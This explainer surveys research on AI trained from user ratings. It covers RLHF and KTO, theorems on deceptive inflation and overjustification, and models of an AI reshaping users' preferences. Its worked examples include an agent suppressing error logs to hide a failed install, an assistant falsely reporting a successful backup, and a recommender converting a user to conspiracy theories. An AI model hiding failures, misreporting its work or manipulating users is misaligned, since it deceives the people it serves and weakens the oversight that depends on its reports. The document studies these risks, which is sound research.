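# Can AI agents trained on user feedback learn to manipulate or deceive the users who rate them?

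## How does a user's rating become an AI's training signal?

Chatbots and other AI agents learn part of their behaviour from ratings. People judge an answer, the developer turns the judgement into a number, and a training program adjusts the AI so that its later answers get higher numbers. Paid raters have supplied most of these judgements, but developers now also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs-up, a heart emoji or an annoyed reply. Training strengthens whatever behaviour produced a good rating, and some researchers worry that flattery or a concealed mistake may produce one as easily as real help.

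### Policies, rewards and RLHF

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot to move a flight to Friday, and then rates the reply. The chatbot's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to say or do. In a modern chatbot, the policy is a language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible reply. The reward is a number attached to the reply, such as +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy generates replies, each reply gets a reward, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. These adjustments are based only on the reward, so if a charming apology got the +1, charming apologies become more probable, whether or not the chatbot moved the flight.

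Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a language model that already follows instructions and then takes three steps.

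First, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Second, the developer fits a reward model, another neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If answer A scores one point above answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Third, the developer optimises the policy against the reward model. The policy writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes up the average of

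r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without it, the policy can wander into text that scores well and reads as nonsense.

The reward model only approximates what people prefer, and optimising a language model hard against it exposes the difference. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. When they trained a language model against one reward model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. Developers now combine RLHF with imitation of good answers and with rewards for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem, so human ratings are one of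 several influences on the finished model.

### Annotators and users

The recipe does not specify whose judgements go in.

| | Annotator feedback | User feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives it | Paid raters working to a developer's written instructions | The people the AI serves, by whatever standard they like |
| What they see | Usually two or more answers to one prompt | Usually one answer, plus whatever follows from it in their own lives |
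| What the model has on them | Little beyond the prompt | The conversation, sometimes a long history or a profile |
| What it costs | A contract with a data company | Almost nothing per rating |

According to Lambert, a small annotation contract costs around $500,000. He also lists an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, since raters have less reason to enjoy an answer that agrees with someone else's opinion. User feedback doesn't allow this separation, because the user who writes the prompt always rates the answer too.

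In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why developers want to train on user feedback. It is free and arrives continuously, so a company can keep retraining a deployed model. Satisfied users come back, which is good for business. The feedback lets the model adapt its language and content to each person. User ratings can also be better informed than an annotator's, because users know what they wanted and whether the code ran, and an annotator often knows neither. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its training signals in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement about an update it withdrew for flattering users.

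### Learning from a single thumb

The formula for preferences above requires a choice between two answers to the same prompt, so a thumbs-up does not fit it. The traveller saw and rated only one answer, and nobody knows how they would have rated another. Some products occasionally show users two answers side by side, but most user feedback is unpaired.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, works with such data directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and a label, good or bad. For each, the method computes

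r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

which is positive if the policy now makes the answer more probable than the starting model did. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. With equal weights on good and bad examples, training maximises σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one. (This β controls how quickly the value levels off.) The intuition that Ethayarajh and colleagues offer is that a blunt push towards the good examples raises z along with r and gains nothing, so the policy has to pick up what makes those answers good.

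The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so examples with an extreme r barely move the policy. This protects against mislabelled data, but training may also skip hard examples that the model should learn from. Developers can also reweight the labels when one kind is scarce. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. KTO matched or exceeded DPO across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. These results show that training can work without pairs, but most of the good and bad labels came from splitting up existing preference pairs, so the experiments don't test how useful live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are.

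### Learning from reactions and replies

Users rarely give explicit ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the probability that a response would get a heart, then used that prediction as a reward alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. An ordinary reward model can therefore also be trained on reactions to single responses, without paired comparisons.

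Written replies are much more plentiful than ratings. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% retried a request with some feedback on the previous answer, and only 1.25% were praise. The simplest way to use such replies is to score particular words. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) adds at most one point for "thanks", subtracts one for "incorrect" or "redo", and uses the total to update a stored profile of that user. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score each action +1, −1 or 0 based on what the user said next. A repeated request counts against the agent, and "thanks, looks good" counts in its favour.

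Reducing a complaint to a single number discards most of its content, which several methods try to keep. *WildFeedback* (2024) turned signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in real chats into 20,281 preference examples. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's complaints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. For requests that drew no complaint, they summarised the user's history into a persona and had a reward model pick the answer this persona would like best.

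In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on users' replies, without a reward model. For example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the same model that reply and recomputes the probability of every token, or word fragment, in its original answer. Training then makes each token more or less probable in future, depending on whether the reply raised or lowered its probability. In tests with simulated users who had fixed style preferences, the trained model beat its starting version over 85% of the time after 50 interactions. The researchers warn that the method cannot tell benign lessons from harmful ones, and that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading answers.

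Developers can also combine these approaches. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), rewards based on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved the recommendations, while corrections made in conversation mainly improved the replies.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that some praise came from users whose improper requests the model had agreed to fulfil. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the scoring is at fault. In their sample of real conversations, a large model fixed the problem a user had raised in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and 70% when it did not. But when only the revision made with the feedback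 had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time.

That is a fair point against AI judges, but the evidence from real conversations is weaker than the percentages suggest. "Fixed" means that another model thought the revision had done what the user asked, which doesn't show whether the user was right. That model's verdicts also agreed only weakly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On artificial errors with a known correction, agreement was much better, at 0.81, and feedback still helped. Users' complaints evidently carry real information, but a developer who trains on them also trains on the users' mistakes.

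### What is good, what users report, what training maximises

The traveller benefits from having a valid seat on Friday, but the feedback they give is a thumbs-up or a "thanks". Training maximises the number that a reward model, or another method of scoring feedback, computes from such responses.

A user's reaction may not match the actual result when the user is polite or cannot see that result. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the attempts that users seemed happy with. A separate frozen model graded the users' reactions, so the agent could not alter its own grader. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so even a correct reading of their reactions could not reveal failures they didn't know about. The grader did interpret the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts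 it selected for training were failures for which the customer had said thanks. In another test, simulated shoppers knew the outcome. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with the best version of the grader performed close to an agent trained on true results, and then their performance slowly declined.

Han and colleagues trained Meta's models on users' hearts partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to return the following week. Companies value return visits, but the researchers say they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. In a live test, the most heavily optimised model drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, roughly 0.128% of responses against 0.1%, but its score on the annotator-trained helpfulness model fell by 16%. It also said goodbye too often, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every turn. People tend to leave a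 heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier learned this pattern and passed it on to the model, whose share of such messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

### Gaming, flattery, deception, manipulation

Feedback gaming means getting good feedback in ways that do not serve the person giving it. Those goodbyes are a mild case. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when doing so conflicts with the facts or the user's interests, as when the airline's chatbot congratulates the traveller on a connection they will certainly miss. Deception means causing a false belief in the user, by statement or omission, because doing so earns reward. "Your flight is changed" counts as deception if the booking system returned an error and such messages have been earning thumbs-ups. Manipulation means influencing a user by exploiting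 a weakness or hiding the purpose of the influence, instead of giving good reasons. A chatbot that cannot change the ticket might play on the traveller's fear of flying until they drop the request. A single reply can fit several of these definitions.

None of the definitions requires showing intent. In the definition of deception, "because" means that false confirmations drew better ratings during training, which made them more frequent. Researchers can test that by comparing the policy before and after training under different rewards. It is a separate and harder question whether the network represents the statement as false or plans around the user's reaction. When Williams and colleagues gave models trained on simulated users' ratings a private scratchpad, some of the text looked like strategy, but far more of it justified whatever training had rewarded, which the researchers call "motivated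 reasoning". A model's account of why it misled someone is therefore weak evidence, whether the account is sinister or innocent.

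## Why can hiding a failure earn a better rating?

People can only rate what they can see. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's test thanked the agent for failures because they had no access to the company's database. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the rater sees only part of what the AI did or caused. This is routine with agents. An assistant that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and one that installs software runs commands in the background, but the user still gives the thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

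*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that RLHF can produce two faults in this situation. The AI can learn to hide its failures, and it can learn to waste effort on proving that its work is good.

### What is good and what looks good

Suppose an agent's work takes the world through a sequence of states s. The return G(s) adds up the rewards along the way, according to what the rater really cares about. The true objective J is the average return that a policy π achieves:

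J(π) = E[G(s)]

The rater doesn't see s. They see an observation o, such as a log file, and form a belief about what probably happened. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability that they give to the sequence s′ after seeing o. The return as they perceive it is an average over these possibilities, and J_obs is the policy's average perceived return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)]

Ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs. When the rater compares two pieces of work, the difference between their G_obs values determines the odds that the rater prefers one to the other. The reward model uses the preference formula from the previous section, so the scores that best fit these choices are G_obs plus a constant. More data doesn't help, because even with unlimited comparisons the reward model would still learn G_obs plus a constant.

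### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

If G_obs(s) is higher than G(s), the rater overestimates the work, and if it is lower, they underestimate it. Let E⁺(π) be the average overestimation under a policy, counting zero whenever there is none, and E⁻(π) the average underestimation. Lang and colleagues define the two faults by comparing a policy π with a truly optimal policy π*:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The rater overestimates the work by more, and the policy looks better.
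- **Overjustification:** E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The rater underestimates the work by less, but the real results are worse.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates inflation and overjustification with childhood chores in the podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is inflating. A child who keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see some cleaning going on is overjustifying. The parents get accurate information, but the cleaning takes longer and disturbs them while they are trying to watch television.

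The main theorem assumes that the state fully determines what the rater sees. Under this assumption, a policy π that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy π* that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof is short. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is:

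E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy π has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the gap on the right side is larger for π. The left side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ combined with the lower J is overjustification.

This argument applies to any two policies where one looks better but is worse, so it isn't specific to reward models. Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO. The argument should also cover training on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, as long as they reflect how good the user believes the result is. Emmons points out that an agent can learn to hide failures through trial and error, without intending to deceive.

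The theorem does not give the size of either fault, and both are defined relative to the truly optimal policy. A policy that misleads its raters does not count as deceptive inflation if the truly optimal policy misleads them just as much.

### A hidden error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent's task is to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent can keep the failure out of the log by adding an instruction to its command that discards error messages. Skipping CUDA altogether produces the same log.

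The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r points because the rater dislikes concealment. The table uses r = 1. The rater's suspicion, h, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when CUDA doesn't appear in the log.

| What happened with CUDA | What the log shows | True return | Perceived return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
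| Installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | 1 − 6h |
| Not attempted | Nothing | 1 | 1 − 6h |

Hiding a failure earns a better rating than showing it when 1 − 6h > −4, or h < 5/6, where h is the rater's probability that silence means a hidden failure. Showing the failure therefore earns the better rating only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. For a penalty of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).

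Suppose the installation works half the time and h is 0.5. An agent that shows its errors has an average return of 3.5, and the rater perceives that return correctly. An agent that hides its errors averages 3 but appears to average 4.5, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, since the rater overestimates the agent's return by 1.5 on average.

More suspicion does not always fix the problem. If the installation works only one time in ten, the best choice is to skip it, for a return of 1. But a rater with h = 0.9 values the silent log at −4.4, because it looks like a cover-up. The agent gets a better rating, −2.5 on average, by attempting the installation openly just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy. This is because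 skipping always leaves the silent log, while trying and hiding any failure leaves it only when the installation fails and otherwise earns a success message.

In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python package, and the installer reports only errors. A successful installation therefore prints nothing, and neither does a skipped one. If the rater trusts that no output means success, the agent learns to skip the installation because it gets rewarded anyway. A suspicious rater instead teaches it to print a long log, which the rater doesn't want to read.

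Lang and colleagues also simulated both examples with an artificial rater. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example the predictions failed in only four settings. The simulations had only a handful of states and no language model, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how often real chatbots behave this way. Williams and colleagues put language models in a comparable position with a simulated booking task.

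### A failed backup

The installation agent gets one rating, and nobody ever discovers the hidden error. Users often find out about real failures later, so here is an invented case with two ratings. An assistant runs a nightly backup, which fails without the user seeing it. If the assistant reports the failure, the annoyed user rates it 3 out of 10, then 7 once the problem is fixed. If it claims success, the user rates it 9, then 1 after discovering that the files are gone.

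Let w be the weight that training puts on the later rating. Honesty earns 3 + 7w and the lie earns 9 + w, so the lie wins by

(9 + w) − (3 + 7w) = 6 − 6w

Lying therefore earns a higher total rating whenever the later rating counts for less than the first. At w = 1, lying and telling the truth score the same. If training uses only the rating given in the same conversation, w is zero and lying scores 6 points higher. This can easily happen by accident, because the user may discover the loss weeks later and complain in a new conversation, and nothing in the data connects that complaint to the original message. Asking users for feedback after the consequences have appeared is one way to raise w.

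Hiding a failure can earn a better rating even if the assistant didn't cause it. Lang and colleagues give an example in which chance alone decides whether an episode starts badly, and RLHF still favours a policy that hides the bad luck. Unlike in the backup case, the agent in their model cannot simply tell the rater that all is well, because what the rater observes depends on the state of the world. They mention, but don't analyse, the further problem of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely reports gains.

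### Does it help if raters are suspicious?

The raters in this theory know that they see only part of what happens, so they give some probability to a hidden failure. They need to know much more to be right on average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons ideally about the environment. Such a rater could grade the agent correctly without watching it, by working out what the policy would achieve.

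They call this case unrealistic, and the CUDA example suggests why such knowledge would be hard to keep up to date. If the rater knew that the agent always hides failures, the rater would take a silent log as certain failure. Hiding would no longer earn a better rating, and training would move the agent towards showing its errors. Silent logs would then disappear, leaving the rater with no evidence for or against the suspicion. If the suspicion faded below 5/6, hiding would earn a better rating again. The rater's suspicion therefore has to match the agent it produces, a difficulty Filan also raises in the interview. A rater who puts the chance of deception at 80% gets an agent that overjustifies, while a rater who puts it at 1% gets one that deceives.

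Even a rater with good judgement also can't make up for missing evidence. Emmons gives the example of a robot working in a room without a camera. The rater may have a sensible estimate of how often such robots do their job, but that estimate doesn't depend on what this robot does, so the ratings give it no incentive to do the work.

### What if failures surface, or lies cost trust?

Hiding a failure would gain nothing if every failure surfaced before the rating and the rater recognised it, because perceived and true returns would then be equal. But raters don't always recognise failures. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand for merely hovering in front of the ball, because from that angle it looked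 like a grasp. A rater can even misjudge work they see in full, such as a mathematical proof they cannot check.

Failures that surface after the rating matter only through the later ratings, and in practice some never surface. Suppose the user discovers the lost backup with probability q and otherwise gives another 9. Suppose too that a user who catches the lie trusts the assistant less, which costs it c points over the ratings that follow. The lie's advantage becomes

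6 + w · (2 − q · (8 + c))

With no trust penalty (c = 0) and full weight on later ratings (w = 1), the lie's advantage is 8 − 8q, where q is the chance of discovery, so lying scores higher unless discovery is certain. With a penalty of 6 points, honesty scores higher once the chance of discovery exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If later ratings count for only half as much, lying still scores higher with the same penalty unless discovery is certain, in which case the two tie.

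Lost trust can therefore reverse the result. Lang and colleagues' model does not include this effect, since the rater's beliefs in it do not change after a bad experience. But lost trust can reverse the result only if the penalty shows up in the training data. A user who leaves angry gives no more ratings, so c may be close to zero in the data even when the damage to the relationship is large.

A larger penalty also makes preventing discovery more valuable, since each reduction in q saves more points. An agent could respond by tampering with the evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) formally defines such interference as an action that leaves the human with a less informative signal about the state than another available action would. Discarding the error messages in the CUDA example fits this definition.

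### Can training correct for what the rater missed?

Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much a training program could recover if it had an exact account of what the rater saw and believed as a result.

Sometimes it can recover everything that matters. In one of their examples, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 2, but the rater learns which one happened from a sensor that is right only two times in three. Beforehand, the rater thinks both actions equally likely. When the sensor reports a, the rater values the outcome at

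(2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0

and when it reports b, at

(1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(2) = 1

The rater's choices show a gap of 1. A program given the rater's beliefs can solve the two equations for the true gap, which is 3.

This works because the two reports stand for different mixtures of a and b. If two outcomes always appear in the same proportions in the rater's beliefs, the feedback reveals only their average. In the general case, B becomes a matrix with one row of probabilities for each observation, and the rater's choices reveal the product B·G up to a constant. What remains unknown is

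ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the return function that averages to zero under all the rater's beliefs. The second, im Γ, contains the return functions formed by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

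The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example but remains in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. A reward function that puts a huge value on success with error messages switched off, and a correspondingly low value on ordinary success, fits the feedback perfectly. An agent trained on that reward function would hide its errors even though the program had modelled the rater correctly.

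The simulations cover two settings of each example, and ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three, including both NumPy settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the other success to luck, since their theory leaves the reward ambiguous there. They also construct a case in which ordinary RLHF finds the best action, but a program with a correct model of the rater may settle on a worse one because a badly wrong reward function fits the feedback equally well.

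The method also needs the full matrix B, which differs from person to person. Small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the proof assumes that there is already no ambiguity. Nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer system, so Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs using features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. If the program is told that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, it can attribute their approval to grasping and not to hovering. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

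Nobody has a list of a real person's features either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. As a preliminary proposal for others to test, they suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. For a product with millions of users, it would have to work for people who know very different amounts about what the agent did.

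## When does it pay to change what the user wants?

In Lang and colleagues' theory, raters can be wrong about what an agent did, but what they care about never changes. Real users' preferences do change, and an AI they talk to every day can help change them. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some weeks later she asks for a burger. An assistant rewarded for her satisfaction could keep reminding her to eat vegetables, or it could soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys the burger without guilt. Soothing her may well earn better ratings, and those ratings would be sincere because her preferences would have changed.

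*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses Alice's case to introduce a mathematical model of preference shifting. Preference shifting means changing what a user wants, or how the user judges, so that good feedback becomes easier to get.

### A reward function that can move

The usual model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, the person has a state too, written θ. This cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change the world and the person together, with probabilities

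T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same burger can be worth −5 to Alice in January and 5 to Alice in March.

Because θ includes beliefs, a user who comes to believe a lie also has a new θ, so the model overlaps with the deception discussed above. Carroll and colleagues would rather treat beliefs separately where possible, but they include them in θ because current methods for learning rewards from feedback can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed belief or a bad mood.

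To say that an AI influenced someone, one needs to know what would have happened otherwise. The comparison here is an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the path that θ takes:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the user. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect, so an incentive can exist even if nothing in the agent represents the user's mind.

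The inaction policy is also the hardest part to apply, because a recommender system has to show something and a chatbot that never answers is an odd baseline. In one example, the researchers use ordinary news as the default, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob judge the AI's actions like this:

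| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob currently doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would come to enjoy them. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the AI to show them even to a Bob who hated them, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

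Now suppose training adds up Bob's reactions as he has them, in the way that a recommender system adds up clicks. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The first conspiracy video costs 100 points, because Bob as he is now judges it. Each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

while doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting Bob wins by 100 to 30, and the lead grows by 90 points with every further step. H is the optimisation horizon, meaning how far ahead the rewards reach that training credits to an action. With any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

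The timing of the rating matters too. Real-time reward uses Bob's judgement from before the video has affected him. If Bob rates the video after it has converted him, a single video gets a reward of 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so converting him brings more reward even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF may resemble this case, because people compare answers after reading them. A thumbs-up in a chat works the same way, since the user rates a reply after it has had the chance to win them over.

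### Long horizons, short horizons and clickbait

The paper's first theorem extends the lesson about long horizons beyond Bob. It covers cases with two cognitive states, where every action has a certain outcome and an influenced person never changes back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose that for some positive number ε,

r̄(after influence) − best r̄(without influence) > ε

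In that case, maximising real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. Changing the user loses a fixed amount of reward, but the gain recurs at every step, so enough steps will always make up the loss. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him loses a fixed 200 points and gains 90 per step, so it makes up the loss after about 2.2 steps.

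A short horizon removes any incentive for influence whose reward would come too late to count, but it can also reward influence that a longer horizon would discourage. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site, which reduces the reward from later items. A recommender that looks only one step ahead serves the clickbait, while one that plans two or more steps ahead at every point serves ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

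Even then, if training counts reward only up to a fixed last step, the best policy serves news until that step and then clickbait, since the clickbait can't lower any later reward that counts. A chatbot trained on ratings from single conversations has such a last step in every conversation.

Some influence is worthwhile only at medium-length horizons. In an example in the paper's appendix, influencing a person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, with the reward falling by one each step after that. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence earns more in total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the person alone earns more for all others. A real product also allows many kinds of influence at once. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile to build a compulsive habit, which takes many steps to produce a net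 gain. Training methods that deliberately shorten the horizon would remove the incentive to build habits but possibly restore the one for clickbait.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

No horizon is safe in general, so Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's changing judgements an AI should maximise. They compare eight objectives on a few small examples. Besides Bob and the clickbait reader, these include Derek, a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it unless the AI pushes him, and he will hate it once he is a poet.

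| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Does it convert Bob? | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The user at each step, as they are then | Yes, from three steps | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as they are at the end | Yes, from one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | No, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Locks in early wishes; pushes Derek into poetry |
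| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the AI | No | Still pushes Derek into poetry; still serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with any influence on θ forbidden | No | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | No, but keeps him converted if he starts that way | Serves clickbait; makes the system less capable |
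| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Only if the chosen version is the convert | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that could arise | No | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Initial reward looks like the safest of these because the AI gains nothing by moving Bob away from his original preferences, but this objective can still reward the AI for reversing changes that Bob makes on his own. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later drifts away from those beliefs, the best policy is to pull him back in. A therapy chatbot trained this way might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user endorsed on the first day. Developers do something similar when they fit a reward model once and then train a policy against it for a long time. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not help, because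 if Bob still believes the theories, he will say again that he wants more conspiracy content.

An AI that maximizes initial reward can even influence users away from the preferences this objective is meant to protect. The AI is scored on Derek's initial ambition and not his later misery, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates each step at −10 points. Similarly, if the clickbait reader's original, trusting self judges every headline, clickbait always scores well, no matter how disillusioned the reader becomes.

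ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, takes the most cautious line. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if every version of the user that could arise rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as that version judges it. Among the policies that pass, the AI must pick one that can't be improved for any version of the user without making it worse for another. This guarantees that no version of the user would have been better off without the AI, by that version's own judgement. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the only policy that passes for him is to do nothing.

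Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either leave some incentive for bad influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. A developer can restrict an AI to help that every version of the user would welcome, which sometimes means no help at all. Otherwise, the developer must decide which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory, people often manage to help friends whose wishes change.

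### How much depends on the numbers?

The examples show that each objective can fail, which takes only one case, but not how often it would fail in a real product. When conversion is worthwhile depends quite a lot on Bob's numbers, which were invented as plausible answers if someone asked each version of him to score the AI's actions. If the converted Bob valued each video at 20 points instead of 100, conversion would be worthwhile only from the thirteenth step. At 10 points or fewer, it would never be worthwhile, because a converted Bob would be no easier to please than the original.

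Adding up the points also assumes that 100 points from the conspiracy theorist are worth as much as 100 points from Bob as he is now. Philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons, even between two stages of one person's life. A defender of real-time reward could say that if Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the penalty he assigns should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers in response, and the increases would never end.

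That dispute is about what an AI ought to maximise. It matters less to what training will produce, because a training program adds up all the ratings it receives, whether or not they are comparable. For a product trained on user feedback, the result depends more on whether users give higher ratings after the AI has changed their minds, and for how long.

### Teachers, trainers and therapists

The same equations also describe much good influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she gets moving, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is too tired to want it. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only those numbers has to treat them the same way. One could add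 the missing information to the model, but the researchers doubt that anyone could do this for an AI that deals with every kind of situation.

Forbidding influence altogether is no answer either, because tutoring and therapy are supposed to change people. ParetoUD would leave Diana on the couch.

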